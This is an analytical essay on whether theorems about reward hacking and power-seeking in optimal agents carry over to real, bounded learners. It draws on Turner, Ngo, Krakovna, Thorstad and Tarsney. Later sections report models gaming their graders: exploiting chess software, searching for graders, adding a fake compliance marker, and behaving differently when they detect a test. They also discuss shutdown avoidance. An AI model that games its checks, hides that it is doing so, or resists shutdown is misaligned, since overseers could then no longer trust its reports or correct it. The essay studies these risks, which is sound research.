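Arbital's example has ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, yet choosing the highest one picks a losing action about 90 percent of the time. The average loss is about $17, compared with $5 for choosing at random. With only one action of each kind, the highest estimate belongs to the losing action 38 percent of the time, and the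 average loss is about $1.50.

This procedure selects for high estimates, so it can favor options with large upward errors even though it doesn't search for errors. Gradient ascent has the same problem because it follows upward errors in the estimated slope. In the example, ten options are enough to cause serious harm, so this part of the case applies to bounded learners without relying on a limit.

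"The Optimizer's Curse" also proposes a remedy: distrust very high estimates in proportion to how noisy they are. Arbital objects that a wide enough search will find flaws in the correction too.

Better information removes some errors but leaves others. In another of Arbital's examples, programmers define human values in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a person shouting "stop!" as evidence about what the definition implies. Later it scans a brain and learns that feeding people heroin would best satisfy the definition, so the shouting gives it no new information about its target. The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI had known too little to act on the mistake. Good behaviour in a weaker system may therefore depend on a limit that its successors will lack.

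The curse does not always cause harm, though. Arbital acknowledges that its exact conditions were still unclear and credits Garrabrant with a case in which maximizing the proxy works well. Suppose the proxy score of each option is its true quality V plus an independent error ε, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Among options with score u, the average true quality is

u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_ε²),

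where σ_V² and σ_ε² are the variances of V and ε. If the variances are equal, half of any high score is error, so an option that scores 4 has an average true quality of 2. This is disappointing, but the highest-scoring option is still the best choice. Harm arises in the ten-action example because the estimates are much noisier for the bad actions.

### Turner's defence of studying optimal policies

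Alex Turner, who had proved theorems about when optimal policies seek power, defended the study of perfect optimizers in an online debate with fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo. He later withdrew the defence and said Ngo had been right, but its three arguments are still a good statement of why optimal policies might matter.

Turner argued that optimal policies are a simplified first problem, like a physicist's spherical cow. He thought it better to start there and then ask which features of real cows matter than to refuse to consider spherical cows at all. In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, Turner (2020) recommends the same approach to research in general, noting that Claude Shannon began computer chess with a perfect algorithm that needed infinite computing power. In Turner's own work on measuring an AI's side effects, imagining unlimited computing power didn't help, but imagining a perfect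 model of the world and a complete description of human preferences made the answer almost obvious. He concedes that the tactic doesn't suit every problem.

One difficulty is that relaxing a problem is supposed to make it easier, but assuming a perfect optimizer makes it harder to write a safe proxy. Unlimited computing power makes it easier to write a chess program, so anyone who can't solve chess with it can't solve chess without it. A proxy that is safe under a perfect optimizer, however, has to withstand every possible exploit, including those a weak optimizer would never find. Failure to write such a proxy therefore doesn't show that it is impossible to write one that is safe under a weak optimizer.

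Turner's second argument was that we can rule out some actions by a capable agent even when we can't predict which one it will take. He could not say how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. Similarly, a superintelligent AI devoted to making paperclips would not keep humans alive to trade with them if we can describe a plan that would make more paperclips, because an AI that capable would not overlook a plan that humans can find.

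This argument requires only an agent at least as resourceful as its critics, not a perfect optimizer, so it is the most useful of the three for bounded systems. If developers can see an exploit that scores higher than honest work, they should not rely on a stronger system to miss it. But the argument depends on the agent trying to raise that score, and Turner accepted that training might produce an agent with some other goal.

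He also argued that anyone who expects a system to be unsafe at the optimum but safe on realistic training paths should have a strong explanation of why. In support, he noted that some common training algorithms provably converge to the optimal policy. He admitted, though, that the proofs cover methods that store a separate value for every situation, and that nobody uses those methods for hard tasks.

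In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky turns a similar demand into a design rule. He thinks that if an AI would cause harm after suddenly becoming omniscient and omnipotent, its designers should treat this as a bug, however unlikely the situation. Similarly, if NASA found that a rare alignment of planets would make a rocket's engines explode, it would fix the code even if no such alignment were due for a century. The rule is a sensible precaution that doesn't depend on the limit argument, so it gives no evidence about how a system with ordinary powers will behave.

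### Boundedness as a source of error

Maier and colleagues add that falling short of the optimum is itself a problem. They criticize what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its training objective. The assumption holds only if approximation, estimation and optimization error are all zero, and in practice none of them is. The trained model therefore differs from the written objective, which already differs from what developers intend. A perfect optimizer would have only the gap between the intention and the written objective, so on this view a bounded learner is in a worse position.

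They argue that the first gap is unavoidable too. Human preferences are vague and depend on context, and people often choose inconsistently, so there may be no exact function to write down. A reward model trained on human feedback has the same three errors as any other trained model. Developers also train a general-purpose system in several stages with partly conflicting objectives, which makes it harder to guarantee how the system will behave.

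To find out what these gaps lead to, Maier and colleagues use theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. Imagine all the models that a training process might produce, and keep only the fraction α with the highest proxy scores. Reducing α corresponds to increasing optimization pressure. The theorems describe how the proxy and the true objective are related among the remaining models as α approaches zero. The answer depends mainly on the tails of two distributions, or how quickly extreme values become rare:

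- If the true objective has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, high scores mostly reflect real quality and optimization remains useful.
- As the error's tail gets heavier, the correlation can fall to zero, and further optimization achieves nothing.
- With heavier error tails still, the correlation can become negative, so that more optimization lowers true performance, in some cases without limit.

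Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They say developers can't locate the turning point in advance, since that would require a formal description of the true objective. They expect loss of control as systems become more autonomous, because staying in operation and resisting correction help with almost any goal. They therefore want to limit optimization, either by stopping training early or by restricting what a model can represent.

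The step to "plausible default" is the weakest part of this argument. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and nobody has measured the relevant tails for a real system. Many unconstrained dimensions don't by themselves produce a heavy tail, because a sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, whose tail is thin. A heavy tail requires extreme errors to be fairly common in at least one dimension, or errors in many dimensions to grow together. Both are possible, particularly when a single exploit can corrupt the whole score, but the argument needs evidence that at least one of them happens.

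### Whether weak search acts like an error in the proxy

The proposed remedy is also hard to reconcile with the claim that boundedness widens the gap. Stopping early increases optimization error, and using a smaller model increases approximation error. If these errors simply added to the damage from a bad proxy, both changes would make matters worse.

A small calculation separates the two effects. Suppose true quality and the proxy's error are independent across options and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. A search examines some of the options and returns the one with the highest score. On average, it gets the following:

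| Search | Proxy score | True quality | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 options | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10 options | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 options, error variance doubled | 4.34 | 1.45 | 2.90 |

Weaker search lowers all three numbers, whereas a noisier proxy lowers true quality but raises the score. This is because options are selected by their score, so an error in the score can help an option win, while searching less only leaves some high-scoring options undiscovered. Missing those options can even help, as in Arbital's example, where comparing two actions loses less on average than comparing ten.

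Estimation error does behave like an error in the proxy. The model that scores best on a small set of examples gets part of its score from their accidental features, and harder training favours those features. Maier and colleagues note that finite data alters the objective, while approximation and optimization errors do not. So their argument is sound for limited data but doesn't establish that limited search or a limited range of policies makes behaviour worse. Those limits could still make it worse if a learner tends to find bad shortcuts before good solutions.

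The argument from boundedness and the limit argument therefore can't both fully apply to the same system. Large errors in search, data and representation keep a system far from the perfect optimizer. A system close to it has few such errors, so its remaining problem is the difference between the proxy and the true goal.

### The premise most in need of evidence

A rising score supports the limit argument only if the system is approaching the proxy's global maximum rather than just doing the task better. A chatbot that learns to give A every time raises both its score and its true quality. Someone who saw only the score would see steady progress towards the maximum and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot was heading for C.

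Arbital describes a similar possibility. Suppose an AI's proxy for happiness is the number of smiles. Covering the world in microscopic smiley faces would give the highest score, but making people happy would also increase the number of smiles. The proxy has several peaks, and the designers want the system to reach one of the lower ones. A learner that climbs that peak will keep improving its score without approaching the highest one.

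Defenders of the limit argument can reply that honest improvement eventually runs out. Once the chatbot always gives A, it can raise its score only by giving C. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this pattern. Reasoning models instructed to beat a chess engine often exploited flaws in the game's software once they had inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play.

The task and the proxy determine how long a system can keep raising its score honestly. A stronger chess player can win more games legally, which postpones the point at which cheating is the only way to score higher. On some tasks that point never comes. For example, if the proxy is the score on a fixed set of tests, a correct program and one that memorizes the expected answers both get full marks. Both optimize the proxy perfectly, so we can't use a theorem about the highest score to predict which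 one a learner will produce.

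## The case that real learners behave differently in kind

People who think real learners differ in kind from perfect optimizers believe that, on nearly every hard task, we can predict what a system will do only by looking at how it learns. They think that knowing the best-scoring policy helps little, even as systems become stronger.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo argued for this view in his debate with Turner. He said that in any environment resembling the real world, the optimal policy is impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power to find. His example was the policy that would maximize a human's reproductive fitness. It would require the best possible arrangement of neurons, and a person who had it would probably be born already knowing an enormous amount. Describing such a person doesn't help anyone predict or change what people actually do.

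Ngo thought the idealized models were worse than inaccurate because they described a different phenomenon. His main example was AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. He called this brute-force search, which he thought was not intelligence and resembled it only in the infinite limit. He also called a table of the best action in every situation a cheat sheet, which matches skill only in very simple cases.

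With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 words. That is too many for a chatbot to learn a separate answer to each, as such a table would require, so a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Each entry in a table can be the best exploit for its own prompt regardless of the other entries, but changing a network to make an exploit more likely on one prompt also alters its answers to others. This can suppress an exploit that scores badly on other prompts, but it can also spread a successful one to prompts where the system never tried it.

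Turner compared optimal policies to a physicist's spherical cow. Ngo replied that some simplified models leave people understanding less than before. In his version of the analogy, the modeller can make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite weight. The model seems to predict, correctly, that the cow will roll downhill, but it actually predicts that the hill will collapse into the cow.

Turner offered an example of the same mistake. Suppose the laws of physics grant godlike powers to anyone who performs a certain convoluted series of actions. Nearly every optimal agent would perform it immediately, but we can't infer anything from this about an agent that has no way of discovering it. Turner also argues from plans that humans can already find, such as avoiding shutdown. That argument doesn't have this problem, but its predictions depend mostly on those plans and much less on the theorem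 about optimal agents.

Ngo also denied that we need to understand optimal behaviour before we can understand anything weaker. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would not take over the world.

Ngo put more weight on the path that training takes. He considered a highly intelligent system that can make long-term plans but has no goals yet. If developers trained it on a random reward function, he expected it to acquire strong instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, which help with almost any aim. A network with random initial weights would probably get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and never form the concept of a goal. The results are very different even though the reward function and the optimal policy are the same in both cases.

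These objections count heavily against theorems whose agent finds the exact argmax, as in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They don't affect Skalse and colleagues' result that nearly every proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, because that result assumes nothing about the optimizer. Ngo's contrast between the two starting points is also less reassuring now that developers apply reinforcement learning mainly to language models that can already make long plans. These models are closer to his first case than to his second.

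Turner eventually wrote that Ngo had been right to call thinking about optimal policies misguided, and that ignoring him had been a serious error that made Turner's own work much less influential. He still thinks his theorems about power-seeking are informative about systems that plan towards an internal goal, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

### One step of policy-gradient training

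Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains what he thinks reward does instead. The essay is about policy-gradient methods that do no planning, such as REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, and its popular successor PPO. In the simplest version, the system samples an action *a*, receives a reward r(a) and changes its weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + η · r(a) · ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The learning rate η scales the steps. Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, and the highest available reward isn't part of it. A larger reward means a larger step towards repeating what the system just did.

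The three-response chatbot, with response B removed, illustrates one step. Response A has a proxy score of 0.62, and the exploit C has a score of 0.64 and a starting probability *p* of 2 percent. The policy has a single weight θ, equal to log(p/(1 − p)), and η is 1. The gradient is 1 − p if the chatbot samples C and −p if it samples A.

- If it samples A, θ changes by 0.62 × (−0.02) = −0.0124, and the probability of C falls from 2.00 to 1.98 percent.
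- If it samples C, θ changes by 0.64 × 0.98 = +0.627, and the probability of C rises to 3.68 percent.

Since the chatbot samples A 98 percent of the time, the average change in θ is about +0.0004. This favours the exploit, but only because of the rare samples in which the chatbot tries it. If C started with a probability of one in a billion, a million samples would have a 99.9 percent chance of never including it, and each of those samples would make C slightly less likely.

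Convergence to the maximum can be very slow even without sampling noise. If the chatbot followed the average step exactly, C's probability would take about 2,800 steps to rise from 2 percent to 50 percent. Starting from one in a billion, it would take about 50 billion steps. A proof that the process eventually reaches the best-scoring response would be correct, but of little use for predicting the result of a training run of realistic length.

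An exploit the system never tries gets no direct reinforcement, but it can still become more likely indirectly. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so a response that scores below the baseline has a negative multiplier. If A scored 1 below the baseline, θ would rise by 0.02 and the probability of C would rise to 2.04 percent, even though the chatbot had not tried C. In a large network, reinforcing one exploit can also make similar exploits more likely.

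Turner uses drugs to explain why proofs of convergence don't carry over to real learners. The value iteration algorithm keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly passes value from each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's present location, and the agent would travel to get it. This would happen even if the agent had never tried the drug, because the algorithm works through every state. A real learner has to learn by trying things, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

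### Missing the maximum and not seeking the score

The sampling argument supports the claim that training need not reach the best-scoring policy. Turner's title makes a separate claim, that the trained system does not itself pursue reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get the reward and leave the task undone rather than complete the task for no reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to it, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button changes its own weights. Turner sees no reason why it would want to press the button. Pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and a robot that cares about clearing trash could foresee that it would then clear less. His collaborator Quintin Pope adds that the robot might still seize the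 button to stop anyone from changing its values, which would be dangerous but would not be reward-seeking.

Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally.

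The claim that real learners miss the maximum and the claim that they don't pursue the score can each be true without the other. A chatbot that always gives C out of habit, because training happened to sample and reinforce it, has reached the argmax without pursuing any score. Another system might pursue the highest score but not be capable enough to find the best exploit. The Goodhart theorems concern what a policy does, not why, so only the first claim is a direct objection to them. The second still matters for exploits that training never sampled, because a system that pursues the score might find them on its own.

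Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback, disagrees with Turner in the comments on the essay. He argues that a system with an accurate model of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it predicts will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should select for the first approach. He thinks limited exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replies that reward and task completion may match in the early examples. The system might then acquire the goal of completing the task and later avoid experiences that would change that goal. He adds that other features of training, such as regularization, could favour a policy with a slightly lower reward.

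Lukas Finnveden points out that Byrnes's defence is plausible if getting reward differs from doing the task only in rare, extreme situations, such as when a system could seize control of the reward. But when people rate a system's answers, it can nearly always do slightly better by working out which answer they will rate highest. Ordinary training would then include many small rewards for thinking about the rater, which the system could receive without exploring anything unusual. This makes Christiano's position more convincing than Byrnes's for chatbots.

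### Developers want higher scores

People who design training methods seek higher reward even if the systems they train don't. They keep algorithms that raise scores and abandon those that get stuck, which pushes the field towards higher-scoring policies, although each training run only makes local changes. Turner has answered that this pressure is probably too weak to produce systems that care about reward. That may be right, but training could still produce policies that score close to the maximum without caring about reward.

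Defenders of his view can point out that, after decades of competition, policy-gradient methods for language models still closely resemble the 1992 algorithm and still reinforce only sampled behaviour. But developers can now draw far more samples, and a one-in-a-billion exploit that a million samples would probably miss is almost certain to turn up in ten billion. To the extent that the case for a difference in kind depends on exploits going unsampled, more computing power makes the difference one of degree.

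### Systems that plan when they run

A system that plans can find an exploit without first coming across it by chance in training. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, with ten options at each step. A policy choosing at random would complete it about once in ten billion attempts. A planner that could tell after each step whether it was getting closer would need to examine only 100 options. If it couldn't detect partial progress, it might have to search nearly all ten billion sequences.

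The main example in this debate was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Its network estimates how good a position is, and a tree search uses those estimates to look ahead before each move. Turner's critics say such a program does optimize its reward. With enough time, the search would follow every line of play to the end, where the rules determine the result, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. The critics also note that Go programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead if that makes victory more certain, because their reward depends only on whether they win.

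Turner replies that most of AlphaZero's strength does not come from searching directly on the reward. The network learned its estimates from past rewards, and it may have learned to value something that was only correlated with them. This account fits a short search well, but a deeper search depends less on the estimates and more on the true result of the game, so the critics are right about the direction of change in a game with exact rules.

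Outside games, a planner usually has to rely on a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of the score. Deeper search then brings it closer to the maximum of those estimates, even where they are wrong. Turner's essay doesn't cover such systems, since a note he added in 2023 restricts it to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. His retraction also didn't rule out applying theorems about optimal behaviour to a planner's internal goal. The case for a difference in kind is therefore weaker for systems that plan than for those that only react.

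### Models that reason about their graders

A model that plans for a high score needs some idea of how the scoring works. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. It reports that metagaming increased in tests of both capability and alignment during one stretch of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 explicitly noted that it was facing such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although developers had not trained it on those tests.

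In one scenario, o3 had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately, and it reasoned about which answers would "maximize final reward". In other cases it searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Metagaming became steadily more common in one scenario while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase.

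This is evidence against the strong claim that trained systems don't pursue the score, but it doesn't show that o3 was approaching the maximum. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same stretch of training. OpenAI also could not tell from the model's written reasoning why it misbehaved.

Some reasoning about graders may never appear in a model's text. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The descriptions mentioned a "compliance marker" for potential checkers, while the model's visible text didn't mention grading. Anthropic called this rare and did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

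For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, researchers sampled 50 points from each of many coding transcripts, used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into text, and checked the text for awareness of a grader. Usually this awareness went no further than registering that a grader existed, but sometimes the model considered how to satisfy it. Both became more common during training, mainly in environments that Anthropic had classed as vulnerable to this kind of exploitation. The translation tool can invent things, so the researchers checked its results against a separate measurement of the model's internal activity, which broadly agreed.

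They also tested cause and effect by suppressing the internal patterns associated with graders. The model then flagged fewer minor choices as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct less and declared less often that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, so awareness of the grader had been helping it score higher, as Christiano's argument would predict. However, the suppression mostly affected how the model presented its solutions and changed their overall content little. Awareness was also much lower in transcripts of real use inside the company. Anthropic ran these analyses on a different version of Mythos 5 from the one it released.

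Turner's account of the policy gradient offers a plausible explanation for these findings. He asked why a system early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. But a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about tests, rewards and graders, and Turner acknowledged that he had not analysed systems that start from such a model. If the model sometimes reasons about its grader and scores better when it does, the update will reinforce that reasoning like any other sampled behaviour. So although the update doesn't reinforce exploits the model has never tried, it could still train the model to look for them.

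Reports from November 2026 concern the related ability to recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

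peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes a small experiment in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the benchmark measured agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and Fable 5.2 may have taken the sentence as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. But if it was responding to what it thought the test measured, the exploits it used in training would be a poor guide to those it might use when it expected nobody to check.

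## The case for restating the results for bounded decision-makers

A third approach is to drop the assumption of a perfect optimizer and look for a weaker property that real learners also have. Researchers have tried this with theorems about power-seeking, the tendency of agents to keep many options open whatever their goals. The first theorems covered only optimal policies, but later ones cover agents that optimize weakly or not at all.

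### The theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V\* is the best total reward obtainable from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself and γ is the discount factor. E is an average over possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

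The paper proves that actions leading to more options tend to be optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the action with more options as favour the alternative. The proof requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Shutdown usually leaves only one option, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

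### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that this conclusion doesn't require optimality. The paper considers any procedure that takes target parameters, such as a utility for each outcome, and gives each outcome a probability. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever it favours A, some rearrangement of the parameters makes it favour B.

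Suppose there are n such rearrangements, all allowed, and no two ever produce the same parameters. Then at least n times as many versions of the parameters favour B as favour A.

For example, suppose a robot can switch itself off or stay on and clean the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen. There are 24 ways to assign the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 to these four outcomes. The table shows how many of these assignments make each choice more likely.

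| Procedure | Staying on more likely | Equally likely | Switching off more likely | Average chance of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: takes the best outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 | 75% |
| Satisficer: picks at random among outcomes worth at least 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 75% |
| Random chooser: picks any outcome | 24 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Stubborn chooser: always switches off | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0% |

The optimizer switches off in the six cases where that outcome has the highest utility. In each case, swapping the utility of switching off with that of any of the three rooms makes the robot stay on. These swaps give 18 different cases, so the optimizer is retargetable with n = 3.

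The satisficer always has two acceptable outcomes. In half the cases both are rooms, and in the other half one is switching off. It never favours switching off, so it meets the definition trivially. If it accepted only outcomes worth 3, it would behave exactly like the optimizer. The random chooser also meets the definition trivially, although changing its utilities has no effect on it. The stubborn chooser is not retargetable, and the conclusion fails for it.

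The first three procedures have the same average because they distinguish outcomes only by utility, so each outcome comes up a quarter of the time across all 24 assignments. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for any procedure that depends only on expected utilities, including Boltzmann optimizers, agents that minimize utility, and quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options.

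So an agent doesn't avoid this tendency just by settling for a good-enough outcome. That answers one objection to the theorem about optimal policies, but it leaves open whether real learners are retargetable.

### Retargetability depends on what a learner can reach

The random chooser in the table picks a random *outcome* and then brings it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. An untrained network is more like a driver who turns the wheel at random, and it may never reach most of the outcomes that the theorem counts.

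A learner's starting policy can also matter more than its utilities. The appendix covers best-of-n sampling only when every option is equally likely to be drawn. Suppose instead that the robot's starting policy switches off 97 percent of the time and cleans each room 1 percent of the time. The result then depends on the number of draws:

| Draws | Utility assignments, out of 24, that make staying on more likely |
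|---|---|
| 1 to 22 | 0 |
| 23 to 34 | 6 |
| 35 to 68 | 12 |
| 69 or more | 18 |

The robot is effectively a stubborn chooser with few draws, but with 69 it is as retargetable as the optimizer, although still imperfect. A bounded learner can therefore be retargetable well before it is optimal, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar difference between algorithms that play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so rewarding it for items elsewhere cannot get it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores far better, to be much more retargetable. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because developers value being able to train one algorithm for many tasks.

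They also conjecture that a procedure that converges to one with this tendency will, under mild conditions, show the tendency itself after a finite time. This would partly support the view that stronger systems approach perfect optimization as a limit. But the conjecture doesn't include an estimate of how long this would take, which is what we need to know about a real training run.

### Krakovna and Kramar's trained agents

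The power-seeking theorems count reward functions, but training doesn't select goals at random from all of them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The paper assumes that the agent learns one of these goals, with each equally likely.

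One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent that enters a new situation and can either shut down or continue. From there it can't return to any state it saw in training, and no reward is negative. Shuffling rewards among the new states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data, so every shuffled version stays in the set of goals that fit.

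The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly. If shutting down is optimal under one of these goals, swapping the shutdown reward with that of one such state makes continuing better. If n states allow this swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 percent.

A state qualifies if the agent can expect more than one visit to it after discounting. For a state where the agent can remain forever, this means reaching it within 22 steps if γ is 0.9, or 459 steps if γ is 0.99. More patient agents therefore have more reasons to continue. However, the proof doesn't cover agents that practised shutting down during training, because training would then constrain the reward for the shutdown state.

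### Turner's objection to random goals

Turner accepted that the conclusion follows from these assumptions but argued that they don't describe trained networks. He doubted that a network learns an internal reward function at all, and he thought a random draw from the compatible set was a poor model of what it does learn.

His evidence was a network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. He had predicted that in new mazes the mouse would tend to go to that corner and search harder for cheese once there, and it did. Most reward functions that fit the training data place no special value on cheese or that corner in new mazes, so one drawn at random would hardly ever produce this behaviour.

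Krakovna replied that the theorem wasn't meant to predict everything the network would do. Whether a mouse wants cheese or a particular corner, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, so we may be able to predict that it will do so without knowing its exact goal. That is plausible for goals that require further action. But training can also reward stopping on request, and an agent that learned to value stopping would have a reason to shut down. Turner's objection therefore succeeds against the 90 percent figure, which depends on equal probabilities, but doesn't rule out a weaker tendency to avoid shutdown.

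*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more narrowly that retargetability extends the 2022 result to more decision procedures, but that "tends to" in that result still describes a range of possible goals and not any particular agent.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad raises broader objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He argues that the theorems don't show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which arguments for existential risk require. Avoiding shutdown is a much weaker tendency. For example, he would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

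He also objects that the theorems ignore designers' choices and model agents as capable enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. His example is a person deciding whether to help an old lady or harm her. There are many ways to harm her, so most shuffled versions of the person's values favour some kind of harm, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

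In the robot example, suppose training makes each of the six assignments that favour switching off ten times as likely as each of the 18 that favour staying on. The optimizer then switches off about 77 percent of the time, even though three times as many assignments favour staying on.

Another of his objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. In it, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, and the agent can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. With nine such states in place of "off" in the robot example, the optimizer would choose Dreamland over the three rooms 75 percent of the time.

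If real agents would behave this way, the danger is easy to remedy. But they are more likely to recognise that all these states amount to being switched off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. This is a serious problem for any argument that predicts behaviour directly from counts of outcomes.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent acts on its own values, so shuffled versions of them matter only if training could easily have produced them. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by excluding goals that don't fit the training data. But they still treat every remaining goal as equally likely, so the objection still applies to what the agent does in new situations.

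### A partial reply from Tarsney

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He points out that Thorstad mainly identifies gaps in the case for power-seeking and doesn't show that agents won't seek power. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree and can have any utility function over the final outcomes. He proves that, in several precise senses, power is useful for most goals. He argues that a default tendency to seek power matters if designers can't be confident that training has removed it.

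But he also proves that power can't be used to rank every pair of options, so it often gives no prediction unless we know something about the agent's goals. He expects power to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome at will could also choose Dreamland, so no goal would favour giving up that ability for its own sake. This argument avoids the problem of counting states.

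Tarsney's reply strengthens the case that power is useful, but it doesn't help extend the result to bounded learners because he assumes that agents maximize expected utility.

### What a Goodhart version would need

The power-seeking theorems don't need to assume optimality because they count outcomes, and the count doesn't depend on how strongly an agent optimizes. Goodhart's law, however, is about what changes as optimization gets stronger. In the three-response chatbot example, best-of-4 sampling improved true quality and best-of-100 made it worse, and a theorem that doesn't distinguish between the two can't explain why.

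Suppose we apply the shuffling argument to A, B and C, keeping their true qualities at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 while shuffling their proxy scores. Any procedure that chooses using only those scores gets an average true quality of 0.633 over the six arrangements, whether it optimizes perfectly or chooses at random. This shows only that choosing by a proxy unrelated to quality is no better on average than guessing. Designers choose proxies that usually track quality, so a useful theorem must cover where those proxies fail and whether a learner reaches those cases.

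It therefore needs an assumption about which policies a learner reaches, which Skalse and colleagues leave to future work. Considering fewer policies is not always enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends their framework to errors in an agent's model of the world and proves a similar impossibility result for large sets of policies, but it has no counterpart to their guarantee that a finite set allows some useful unhackable proxy.

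One simple version uses the probability q that a learner ends up with an exploit. If exploits have a true value of at most J_bad and all other policies have at most J_max, then

expected true value ≤ q · J_bad + (1 − q) · J_max.

In the chatbot example, J_bad is 0.4, J_max is 0.9 and the starting policy has a true quality of 0.743. Any learner that returns C more than about 31 percent of the time therefore does worse than the starting policy. This holds for reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling or any other method, even if the learner doesn't find the argmax.

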